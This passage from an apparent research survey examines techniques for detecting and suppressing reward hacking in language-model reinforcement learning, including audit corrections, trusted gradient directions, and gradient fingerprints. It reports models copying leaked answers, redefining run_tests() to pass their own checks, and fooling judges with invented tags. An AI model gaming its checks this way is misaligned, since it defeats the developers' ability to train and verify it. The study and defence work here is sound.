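The second case follows from the fact that g is the sum of the gradients for correct answers and hacks, so removing the component along g from each leaves two vectors that sum to zero. With exact gradients, rewarding audited correct answers would therefore produce the same projected correction as penalizing audited hacks. For the same reason, the correction weakens as correct answers become rare, so developers should start auditing while correct answers are still common.

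### Conditions for the guarantee

The main theorem treats training as a continuous flow along exact gradients and requires three conditions to hold throughout:

- The probabilities change smoothly, and the model has some chance of producing both correct answers and hacks.
- The audits cover every hack that the model might produce.
- ‖h′‖² is at least κ × p × q for some positive constant κ, where p is the probability of acceptance and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks.

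The first two conditions are enough to show that acceptance keeps its growth rate at each moment and that hacks become less likely whenever λ exceeds the threshold above. The third gives a bound over time:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + [D / (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how quickly the uncorrected reward gradient would raise the log odds of a hack against a correct answer. Suppose half of the accepted answers are hacks at the start, D is 1 and λκ is 5. At t = 1, hacks make up at most 5.3% of accepted answers, and this maximum then falls toward 5%. Doubling λ halves the remaining share if D and κ stay the same.

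The third condition assumes much of what developers would want to find out, because it rules out the parallel case in advance. They also can't easily check it before training. Partial audits can also work if the projected gradient of the audited hacks points in roughly the same direction as the projected gradient of all hacks. Choosing the audited answers at random achieves this on average, but the correction from a single batch can still point the wrong way.

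### Projection as a change of weights

The formula for the update can be rearranged. If α stands for (g · h) / ‖g‖², then

g − λ × h′ = (1 + λα) × g − λ × h

The right-hand side gives the reward gradient a larger weight and subtracts the unprojected hack gradient. When α is positive, the projected correction points in the same direction as an unprojected one of strength λ / (1 + λα) and is 1 + λα times as long. Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights of the tasks, and this correction similarly changes the weights of hacks and correct answers.

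This matters for the bandit experiments of Moya and colleagues. They used a log-linear policy, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and made correct answers, hacks and rejected answers equally likely at the start. They chose the features so that the gradients for hacks and correct answers overlapped, computed all gradients exactly, and repeated the experiment with ten random draws of the features. With full audits and a correction strength of λ = 6, the projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct answers throughout, while the unprojected correction reduced both at first.

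The chosen feature averages determine how quickly each probability changes at the start:

| Update | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| Unprojected correction, strength 6 | −1.65 | −0.17 |
| Unprojected correction, strength 2 | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| Projected correction, strength 6 | −0.22 | +1.02 |

At strength 2, the unprojected correction would also have reduced hacks and increased correct answers. Any strength from about 1.3 to 4.1 would have done so initially. The projected correction at strength 6 is equivalent to an unprojected one at strength 1.4 with a step 4.3 times as long. The early loss of correct answers therefore came from too strong a correction, and a lower strength would have prevented it without projection. With projection, however, the exact strength matters less, which helps when the right value is unknown.

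The researchers also varied the share of answers that could ever be audited, using six levels from none to all. Higher coverage led to fewer hacks at the end. They repeated these tests with a small neural network that learned its own features, again with ten seeds. Hacks remained common at low coverage and almost disappeared at high coverage.

### The language model experiment

The language model test used the digit-replacement task from the previous section, on which ordinary GRPO reduced correctness to 2.2%. The researchers trained only an adapter. In each of the 20 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to each of two prompts, for a total of 320 answers per run.

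Moya and colleagues subtracted the correction after the optimizer AdamW computed its step, so AdamW's rescaling couldn't distort it. They made the correction at least as long as AdamW's step. Both versions followed the same rule for length, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the bandits.

The corrected runs started from the same two models as the uncorrected runs. Model 1 began with 30.5% correct answers and 39.1% hacks, and model 2 began with 31.2% correct answers and 49.2% hacks. The table gives percentages of all answers to test prompts after training, averaged over five seeds.

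| Starting model | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct, unprojected | Hacks, unprojected | Correct, projected | Hacks, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 98.4 | 1.2 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | Half | 97.2 | 1.9 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | A quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | All | 98.9 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 1.2 |

Both corrections reversed the collapse in every run, and auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them. With the projected correction, auditing only a quarter reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The projected correction's final results were slightly worse than the other correction's in every row, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

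Projection did speed up learning. With full audits, starting model 1 reached 85.0% correct answers after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it. After ten rounds, the figures were 98.1% and 90.0%. Correction without projection temporarily lowered acceptance in four of the five runs. These intermediate scores come from only 32 answers per run, so they are rough.

The task favored any method that uses audits. The researchers had already trained the model on correct solutions, so the correction mostly had to restore a skill rather than teach a new one. Hacks were also common from the start. If only 1% of answers were hacks, auditing at a 25% rate would catch a hack in about 4% of 16-answer rounds, and the other rounds would have no hack gradient to subtract. With 256 answers per round, audits would catch at least one hack about 47% of the time.

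With full audits, developers could simply use the audit results as the reward and run ordinary GRPO. Moya and colleagues did not test this comparison either.

### A test on larger models

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of turning audits into rewards, with projected audit correction as a baseline. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown-Code arithmetic task, starting from a model that hacked in about 25% of its answers. The auditor was a reliable second program.

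The original projection rule destroyed the model's behaviour within one step. The adapted rule measures angles in a way that accounts for AdamW's rescaling, and the strength of its correction was chosen on a separate saved model. The table gives percentages of all answers in the last ten of 40 training steps. Apart from the full audit, every method audited about 28% of accepted answers.

| Use of the audits | Hacks | Correct | Number of audits |
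|---|---|---|---|
| Projected correction | 64.8 | 18.1 | 2,006 |
| Same correction without projection | 15.2 | 26.5 | 1,639 |
| Reward penalty, random groups | 50.1 | 40.4 | 2,368 |
| Reward penalty, groups with fewest accepted answers first | 0.1 | 43.2 | 1,403 |
| Reward penalty, every accepted answer | 0.1 | 48.1 | 5,089 |

These are single runs, and the adapted method no longer has the original guarantee, so the results don't show that projected correction must fail on larger models. But Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible. The ordinary reward still reinforces hacks at every step, and a correction orthogonal to the reward gradient cannot directly cancel that reinforcement. The bandit calculation above shows the same weakness, since the projected correction reduced hacks far more slowly than an unprojected one of equal strength.

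Li and colleagues also estimated how much the gradients for hacks and correct answers overlap in the programming environment of Wong and colleagues. Using 864 prompts and a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned to redefine `run_tests()`, they found a cosine similarity of 0.50 between the two gradients. At that value, removing the hack direction would leave the gradient for correct answers with 75% of its effect. This is one estimate from one saved model, but it suggests that the gradients overlap substantially but not completely.

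### Penalties without projection

The successful penalties in the table change only the reward of an audited hack, so they don't require comparing gradients. The size of the penalty matters because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The group in the first section has one hack, which passes and earns 1, and 15 failures, which earn 0. If an audit lowers the hack's reward to 0, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If it lowers the reward to −1, the hack's weight changes from +15/16 to −15/16, so training discourages the hack as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

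An unaudited hack gets the most reinforcement when few other answers in its group pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest accepted answers first. In the programming environment, auditing a third of the accepted answers this way reduced hacking to at most 0.2% of answers in all three runs. Auditing random groups with the same penalty left it between 36% and 52%, compared with 53% without audits. The targeted method also used about half as many audits, with about the same accuracy on new problems.

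The targeted method had a fairly sharp threshold for the audit rate. It removed hacking in both runs when the researchers audited 20% of accepted answers, but left hacking at 40% and 45% when they audited 10%. In another run at 10%, they multiplied the corrections by about three and hacking disappeared, so stronger corrections can sometimes make up for a low audit rate.

Projected audit correction divides by the audit probability, which makes the correction right on average but noisier. In the arithmetic task, a version of the penalty weighted this way reduced hacking to below 1%, but its accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than the targeted method's. A full audit, which has no sampling noise, came within about two points of the targeted method in all three runs. The loss therefore seems to come from the noise and the choice of audits, not from the update that the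 weights are meant to reproduce.

### When the audit itself is incomplete

Even a perfect audit of every accepted answer can leave some hacking. When Li and colleagues gave each audited hack in the programming environment the reward of an ordinary failure, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of answers late in the three runs. Many programs solved the exercise but also redefined `run_tests()`. These programs pass an audit of correctness and keep their full reward, which helps preserve this behavior. The stronger penalty removed both the hacks and almost all attempts to redefine the function.

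Neither group tested auditors that make mistakes. We can see what could go wrong by replacing true correctness with the auditor's verdict in the theorem of Moya and colleagues. Suppose an auditor recognizes programs that redefine `run_tests()` but approves programs that have memorized the test answers. The correction moves probability from the first kind to the approved answers as a group, which includes the memorized ones. Projection keeps acceptance growing, so the reward would not reveal the problem.

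Li and colleagues likewise expect a flawed auditor to push a model towards the auditor's blind spots. Their own auditors were programs that were reliable and cheap to run. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their runs lasted 40 steps and began after hacking had emerged. It is unknown whether hacking would return in longer training. On long agent tasks, an audit might require a person to read a large set of code changes, and nobody has tested projected audit correction under those conditions.

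## Keeping updates inside directions learned from clean data

An audit can only correct hacks that the auditor recognizes. Deng and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require recognizing them, called trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA). They found that the main directions of parameter updates change more in hacking runs than in clean ones. TDGA uses clean data to estimate the update directions of genuine learning, then keeps only the part of each later gradient that lies in those directions. In their experiment, models trained with TDGA still solved about half of the test problems after two passes through the data, while ordinary training had reduced true performance to zero by then. But the study didn't include the comparisons needed to tell whether the clean data mattered or the method simply slowed training down.

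### From clean examples to approved directions

TDGA treats each weight matrix of the network separately. A weight matrix W turns an input vector h into an output vector W × h, so a change ΔW in the weights changes the output by ΔW × h. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such change as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and moves the output in one direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ measures the piece's strength, and the strongest piece comes first. The output directions are orthogonal and have length 1.

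The method has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning, and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Decompose each change and keep the K strongest output directions, u₁ to u_K. K is the rank of the method.
3. Give each direction a weight αᵢ equal to its singular value divided by the sum of the K singular values, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. During reinforcement learning, replace the gradient G of each matrix with

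G′ = α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG

The term uᵢuᵢᵀG is the part of the gradient that moves outputs along uᵢ. Everything outside the K approved directions disappears.

Suppose a matrix has three outputs, and the two strongest clean directions are the first two coordinates, with singular values 3 and 1. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, so TDGA changes a gradient column of (0.4, 0.4, 2) to (0.3, 0.1, 0). It removes the large third component whether that component came from a hack or from a genuine solution unlike the clean examples. It also keeps, at reduced strength, any part of a hack's gradient that lies along the first two coordinates.

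The earlier methods need somebody to find the hack direction, or at least an objective that conflicts with it. TDGA needs only clean examples, so it could in principle block hacks that nobody anticipated. But it may also block skills that the clean examples don't teach.

The restriction applies only to a matrix's outputs. The matrix can still learn to respond to new input patterns, including a leaked answer in the prompt, as long as the change in its output lies along the directions learned from clean data.

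### Problems that leak their answers

The test environment comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used problems from Big-Math, a large collection of math problems with known answers, and put the correct answer at the start of each prompt, disguised as a problem ID. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by copying the ID. A model trained this way failed when the researchers removed the ID or replaced it with a wrong number. When it gave the leaked answer, its written reasoning could still look like an honest attempt to solve the problem.

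Making the leak harder to use only delayed the hacking. When the researchers wrote 12 as 3×3+3, for example, models took longer to exploit the hint, but the reward eventually approached 1.0 in every version. A defence that only delays hacking can therefore appear to prevent it if training stops early. Hacking and honest models also moved away from the starting model by similar amounts, as measured by KL divergence. The size of the change is a poor sign of hacking here, so it is reasonable to look at its direction instead.

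Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 24,379 of these problems and held out 1,498 for evaluation. They measured true reward on problems without the leak. During training, the model wrote eight answers per prompt.

### How far the main direction turns

The idea for TDGA came from comparing a clean run with a hacking run. Deng and colleagues computed the total change in each weight matrix from the start of training to step 20 and to step 80. They measured the cosine similarity between the strongest output directions of the two changes. Averaged over layers, the similarity was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run. In the layers where the direction changed most, the hacking run's similarity sometimes fell below 0.1. The pattern was the same when they compared the five strongest directions.

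Some similarity is automatic, because the total change by step 80 includes the change by step 20. If all 80 steps had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions, the two total changes would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The strongest singular direction may not behave exactly like the total, but the average of 0.6 should probably be compared with about 0.5 rather than zero.

An ordinary run with leaked answers learns to hack between steps 20 and 80. The model's behaviour changed drastically during that time, so the change in the direction of its updates is not very surprising. An honest model's updates might change direction similarly if it learned a new skill halfway through training, but Deng and colleagues did not test this. The measure would also be difficult to use as an alarm, because a developer would need to know how much change in direction is normal for the task.

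### Delayed hacking and avoided collapse

In ordinary training, the proxy reward climbed to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Deng and colleagues also tried gradient regularization (the method of Ackermann and colleagues) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors parameters whose loss changes little under small disturbances. Both delayed the climb only slightly. With TDGA at rank 1, the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps, and at ranks 5 and 10 it stayed below that level for about 200 steps.

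The table gives the true reward after one and two epochs (full passes through the training data) and at its highest point.

| Method | One epoch | Two epochs | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

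The difference in true reward is very large after two epochs, but small when each run is measured at its peak. TDGA raised the peak from 0.505 to between 0.522 and 0.541, so nearly all of its benefit comes from preventing collapse. If each evaluation used all 1,498 held-out problems, sampling error alone would be about 0.013 per score, so the smaller differences between peaks mean little. A developer who could measure true reward during training could stop an ordinary run at its peak and lose at most 0.036 compared with TDGA.

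TDGA's scores seem about as high as can be expected from this model. The same model reached 48.4% true accuracy with clean prompts in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), though on a somewhat different test.

The two-epoch column shows ranks 5 and 10 at a favorable moment. If the batch size that Deng and colleagues report counts answers, each step covers 256 prompts and two epochs end near step 190, about ten steps before those models began to hack. Only rank 1 has data from well after that.

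Deng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a lower rank suppresses hacking more strongly but leaves the model less freedom to learn. The peaks fit this description, rising from 0.522 at rank 1 to 0.541 at rank 10, though the rise is partly within sampling error. The later hacking at ranks 5 and 10 suggests that a model can learn this hack using mostly directions from clean training, as one would expect if hacks and genuine solutions overlap.

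All of these results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, one environment and apparently one run per method. Deng and colleagues presented the work at a workshop and call it preliminary.

### Better directions or slower learning

TDGA discards most of the gradient, and that alone could delay hacking. In a matrix with 2,000 outputs, a randomly chosen direction contains on average 1/2,000 of the gradient's squared length, so the part that remains at rank 1 is about 2% as long as the original. The approved directions presumably contain more of the gradient than random ones do. Even so, with plain gradient descent and an unchanged learning rate, the weights would change much less at each step, even if the directions had nothing to do with honesty.

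The optimizer Adam would change this calculation, because its rescaling would restore most of the lost step length but also turn the step away from the approved direction. At rank 1, Adam would replace u₁ with a vector whose entries have the same signs but equal magnitudes. If u₁'s entries are normally distributed, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.80. Deng and colleagues don't name their optimizer, so it is unclear how much TDGA shortened the steps or how well they stayed inside the approved subspace.

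The true reward at rank 1 is evidence against a uniform slowdown. Ordinary training saturated the proxy reward in about 50 steps, and rank 1 had not done so after 400, so a uniform slowdown would have to be at least eightfold and should have slowed honest learning by the same factor. But rank 1 reached a true reward of 0.516 within one epoch (about 95 steps), which is above the peak of the ordinary run.

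This argument fails if the model could already solve half the problems when reinforcement learning began. Deng and colleagues don't report the true reward at the start or make clear whether reinforcement learning began from the model trained on clean examples or from the original model. If it began from the model trained on clean examples, that training may have produced most of the final score, and TDGA may have done little more than keep the model from changing. Rank 1's nearly constant true reward (0.522, 0.516 and 0.514) would also fit that explanation.

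Three further runs would help to decide:

- **Ordinary training with a lower learning rate.** If it preserved true reward equally well, there would be no need for approved directions. The coding experiments in *SimHack* make this comparison important, because changing the learning rate markedly changed when hacking set in, even with the same starting model.
- **TDGA with random directions.** If random directions gave the same protection, the clean data would be irrelevant. A tiny random subspace isn't automatically safe, however, as the *Safety Anchor* result showed.
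- **Clean supervised training alone.** If it reached a true reward of about 0.52 by itself, the reinforcement learning would have added nothing.

Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on their finding that easier problems reduce hacking. They suspected that slower learning might only have delayed the hacking, so they doubled training from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates hardly changed, which suggests that the reduction was real. The reduction from TDGA at ranks 5 and 10 did not last through longer training, and Deng and colleagues do not report a longer run for rank 1.

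The random-direction test has already produced a discouraging result for a related idea. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training uses its own directions in parameter space in five open models. They decomposed the weight changes from safety training and from general alignment training, which also teaches a model to be helpful, to find the strongest directions. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and projected the new weight changes onto those directions.

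Keeping updates within the strongest directions preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping them within random directions, but it also preserved more of the harmfulness. When the researchers trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the strongest directions instead, mathematical skill and harmfulness fell together. They conclude that restricting updates to these directions controls how much behaviour changes, but not whether it improves or worsens.

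If TDGA's directions are similar, they are the ones along which any training has a large effect, and the protection comes from the restriction itself. Ponkshe and colleagues projected finished weight changes rather than each gradient, and studied harmful answers rather than reward hacking, so their result is a reason for caution about TDGA but doesn't refute it.

### Supervised directions in reinforcement learning

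Supervised training may also be the wrong place to look for approved directions. TDGA builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which decomposed the weight changes from reinforcement learning in the same way. On average, the strongest piece alone, rescaled to the size of the full change, recovered about 99% of the model's reasoning performance. This piece also developed almost linearly during training. These results suggest one direction per matrix could be enough for genuine learning.

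But the same researchers found neither property in supervised fine-tuning, which changed the weights by 10 to 100 times as much and spread the useful changes over more directions. TDGA nevertheless takes its directions from a supervised run. Deng and colleagues don't report how closely these match the directions of clean reinforcement learning, although their clean run would have allowed the comparison.

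*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to expect a mismatch. They found that supervised training concentrates on a network's principal weights, those that contribute most to the strongest singular directions of the original matrices, while reinforcement learning mostly avoids them. When they allowed reinforcement learning to update only the principal weights, it did markedly worse than with any other choice they tried. This evidence is indirect, because those weights are not the same as TDGA's approved directions. Still, restricting updates to a subspace learned from supervised examples could hinder reinforcement learning in general, including the learning of hacks.

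A short run of reinforcement learning on clean prompts might supply better directions. It would need problems known to be free of loopholes, and a developer with many of those could train on them directly. TDGA is most useful when there are enough clean examples to estimate a few directions but too few to teach the whole task.

The clean examples also have to be free of hacking. *Countdown-Code* mixed demonstrations of hacking into the supervised data that models saw before reinforcement learning. A 5% share was enough to cause hacking later in most of the models, although it started more slowly than with larger shares. With TDGA, such examples could do additional damage by adding the hack's direction to the approved ones. Deng and colleagues don't state how many clean examples they used, and they didn't test contaminated ones.

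They mention early positive results from repeatedly updating the approved directions during training. This could relax the limit on what the model can learn, but it would need a continuing supply of clean examples.

### Flat regions as a rival explanation

Ackermann and colleagues locate the problem in a different geometric property. They argue that hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the parameters would lose much of the reward, and that the proxy is more accurate in flat regions. Their method, gradient regularization, pushes the model towards flat regions by maximizing

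proxy reward − γ × ‖gradient of the proxy reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a peak with curvature c, the gradient at distance x has length c × x. A peak ten times as sharp therefore gets 100 times the penalty at the same distance. The method needs no labels, audits or clean examples.

The link between flatness and accuracy depends on pairs of similar answers. Under the paper's assumptions, a peak that is flat in parameter space is also flat in the space of answers, so a slightly different answer gets nearly the same proxy reward. Now suppose that the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most d, but their proxy rewards differ by more than K, which is larger than d. The proxy must then be wrong about the pair. If such pairs make up a share P of the pairs that the model writes, the proxy's average error in predicting which answer people prefer exceeds that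 of the true reward by at least

2 × (s(K) − s(d))² × P

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in reward into the probability of a preference, and the error is the usual logarithmic loss. With d = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 0.1, the excess error is at least 0.013. Flatter regions contain fewer of these pairs, which removes one source of error. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that the distance between them is meaningful, and neither is obviously true of text.

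Gradient regularization did well in Ackermann and colleagues' own experiments. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, with another small language model judging its answers. The model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. After training, it solved 1.9% with no penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In similar unregularized runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented tags, and the gradient norm grew as the hacking began.

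Gradient regularization also helped, though by less, in settings without such an obvious hack. On harder mathematics problems, where a rule checked the answers, regularization raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. In a test of general instructions with a 3-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the regularized model's answers to reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no penalty.

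The method probably fails in the leaked-answer environment because copying the ID isn't a sharp peak. Copying works on every prompt and doesn't depend on a peculiar wording that a small change would spoil. GRPO also makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same reward. A model that copies the ID every time therefore has a reward gradient of zero and incurs no penalty, while an honest model that solves half of the problems still has a gradient and is penalized.

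Ackermann and colleagues warn about this possibility. Their theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong, and they note that gradient regularization could even cause hacking if such regions exist. They had not seen an example. The leaked answers look like one, although nobody has measured how flat the hack is.

The failure of SAM adds little independent evidence, because SAM amounts to gradient regularization with particular settings. To estimate the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues compute one gradient g₁ at the current parameters and another, g₂, after a small shift of size ε × g₁ in the direction that makes the objective worse. Their code then combines the two as

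g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the result is g₂. SAM also updates the model with the gradient from a shifted point, but it fixes the length of the shift.

Tuning may account for some of the gap between gradient regularization and TDGA. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, twice the rate that Ackermann and colleagues chose for gradient regularization, and they don't report the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues had to tune that strength in their experiments on human preferences. A stronger penalty might have delayed the hacking further, but if the hack really is flat, the penalty wouldn't favor honest solutions over it at any strength.

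## Telling hacks from genuine solutions by their gradients

Before a method can remove a hack gradient, it needs labels for the hacks, and the gradients themselves might provide some of them. If copying a leaked answer and solving a problem change the parameters in different ways, the gradients of individual answers should fall into groups, and a person could label the groups by inspecting a few answers from each. Wang and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Gradient Fingerprint, which found hacks better than methods that read the model's text. But in a programming environment with a different hack, simple directions in gradient space identified hacks poorly, and even a direction fitted to the true labels did only moderately well.

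The theorem of Moya and colleagues still applies here, so only the inspection can show which group contains the hacks.

### From an answer to a fingerprint

Gradient Fingerprint starts from the gradient of one answer's log probability, the vector that GRPO multiplies by the answer's weight. For a whole model this vector has billions of entries, so the method shortens it in three steps:

1. Choose five layers. Each layer transforms the model's hidden states (its internal values for the text so far), and the method keeps the five layers that change their direction most.
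2. Insert small adapters into those layers and compute the gradient for the adapter parameters only.
3. Multiply this gradient by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 numbers, then rescale the result to length 1.

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve angles, so the compression loses little information. After compression, two orthogonal gradients typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The rescaling discards the gradient's length and keeps its direction.

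An algorithm called k-means then divides the fingerprints into two clusters. It assigns each fingerprint to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats. To find out which cluster contains the hacks, an expert inspects the 16 answers closest to each center. In the experiments this expert was a language model, GPT-5.3, which didn't know what the loophole was. The cluster with more apparently genuine solutions counts as the clean one. Every answer then gets a score

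hack score = e^(−d_H) / (e^(−d_H) + e^(−d_G))

where d_H and d_G are its squared distances from the centers of the hack cluster and the clean cluster. With distances of 0.6 and 1.0, for example, the score is 0.60. Thirty-two inspections therefore produce a label for every answer in the sample.

The inspections identified the right cluster but made the clusters look purer than they were. At one point in the code experiment, GPT-5.3 judged all the inspected answers near the clean center genuine and none of those near the other center. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the leaked answer in the prompt with a wrong one to expose copying. By this test, only 55% of the clean cluster was genuine, as was 9% of the other. In an early phase of the Big-Math experiment, 82% of the clean cluster and 34% of the other were genuine.

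### How well the clusters matched the hacks

The researchers tested the method on three tasks. The first was the Big-Math environment from the previous section, where a fake problem ID leaks the answer, and the second was a set of programming problems with a similar leak. The third was AR-LSAT, which has multiple-choice logic puzzles and no leak. In AR-LSAT, a response counts as a hack if it reaches the correct choice through reasoning that GPT-5 judges to be faulty.

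Gradient Fingerprint was compared with a language model that reads the written reasoning and with TRACE, the detector from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at various points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still earns the reward with most of its reasoning missing, it probably didn't need the reasoning.

The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are flagged correctly) and recall (the share of target answers that the detector finds). On both code and logic, Gradient Fingerprint scored about 80% and TRACE about 60%. The text monitors scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic, but they were open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and one as strong as GPT-5.3 would presumably have narrowed the gap.

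The Big-Math experiment also included detectors based on hidden states and on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize what a text is about. The table gives F1 scores at four points in training.

| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Clustered hidden states | Clustered text embeddings | Classifier trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
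| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Gradients beat hidden states by 0.06 to 0.12 in the first three rows. The trained classifier's low score is odd, because it was trained with labels and the clustering of the same hidden states used none. The clustered hidden states are probably the safer baseline to compare gradients against.

By step 20, hacks made up 92% of the answers, and all three clustering methods failed. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so when nearly every answer is a hack, it splits the hacks between clusters. On the logic puzzles, a third cluster appeared later in training, which also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues reply that detection matters most before hacking takes over. This is reasonable, but developers would have to start looking for hacks before they had an obvious reason to.

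F1 also depends on which answers count as the target, which the paper doesn't specify. The score of 0.16 suggests that the targets were the genuine solutions. When 92% of the answers are hacks, a random split into halves would score about 0.14 if genuine solutions were the target and 0.65 if hacks were.

If so, the early Big-Math results are less impressive than they look. In a comparison of answer lengths at step 5, 261 of 370 answers were genuine. If the detection test had the same mix, calling every answer genuine would give an F1 of 0.83, higher than the fingerprints' 0.77. On the logic puzzles, only 32 of 258 answers were genuine at step 5, and the same rule would give an F1 of 0.22, so an F1 of about 0.8 is a strong result there.

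A fingerprint depends on the problem as well as the answer. A model is more likely to copy the leaked answer when a problem is too hard for it, so the clusters may partly separate hard problems from easy ones. Topic alone doesn't explain the results, since text embeddings did worse. But surgery on a GRPO update has to separate answers to the *same* prompt, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well the fingerprints do that.

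### Training on the answers that pass

To suppress hacking, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with the leak and stopped it early, at step 10 on Big-Math and step 20 on code. They had the model answer the training problems, kept the answers that the verifier accepted, and discarded those that looked like hacks. They then trained the model on the remaining answers with ordinary supervised learning.

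The table gives true accuracy, in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An answer counts as correct only if the model also gets the problem right when the prompt leaks a wrong answer.

| Training | Big-Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| Leaked answers, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Leaked answers, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Stopped early, then random accepted answers | 32.0 | 15.9 |
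| Stopped early, then answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Stopped early, then answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 |

Stopping early accounts for 24.8 of the 31.4 points gained on Big-Math, where the score rose from 5.7% to 37.1%. Choosing answers by fingerprint instead of at random added 5.1 points on Big-Math and 7.4 on code. The tests had 440 and 271 problems, so each score has a sampling error of more than two points. The advantage over random selection on code is probably real, but the advantage over TRACE on Big-Math could easily be chance.

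On code, filtering mattered more because unfiltered training made the model worse than it was at the early stop. Training on the fingerprint selection also reduced accuracy on prompts that leaked the correct answer, from 49.5% to 32.8%, while true accuracy rose, so the model evidently relied less on the leak. On the logic puzzles, accuracy was 53.5% with fingerprints, 50.4% with TRACE and 48.3% with random selection.

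Gradient Fingerprint uses gradients to rank answers and discard some of them, then trains the model on the full, unprojected gradients of the rest, so it is not gradient surgery. The filter misses some hacks. On Big-Math, 12% of the answers it selected failed the test with a wrong leaked answer. And if an honest answer's gradient also makes hacking more likely, the filter does not remove that effect.

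The clusters could in principle supply a direction for surgery. Take the code clusters above, with 55% and 9% genuine solutions. If the labelling errors were random, the difference between the two clusters' average gradients would be

(0.55 × s_G + 0.45 × s_H) − (0.09 × s_G + 0.91 × s_H) = 0.46 × (s_G − s_H)

where s_G and s_H are the average gradients of genuine solutions and hacks. The result is shorter than the true difference but points the same way, and projection depends only on direction. So even quite impure clusters could work. The weak point is the assumption of random errors, because k-means sorts answers by their gradients. A hack in the clean cluster is there precisely because its gradient resembles those of the other clean answers.

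### The LeetCode environment

The contrary evidence comes from the programming environment in which models redefine `run_tests()`. *Steering RL Training*, a research post from December 2025, introduced this environment, and Wong and colleagues later extended it. The exercises come from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The prompt mentions that `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace it. A program counts as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones.

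Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end of training, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it solved the exercise but still replaced the tests. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the model had learned more than how to write one name.

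In some hacks, the replacement function did nothing or printed the results without checking them. In others, it checked only the easy examples from the problem description or contained wrong test cases that matched the program's own mistakes.

Some of this hacking may have come from confusion. When the prompt explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, the hacking rate was only about 21%, though this was a single run. The post argues that the remaining hacking shows the model wasn't merely confused. That seems right for the 21%, but it leaves open what caused the hacking that went away.

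### Directions built from example pairs

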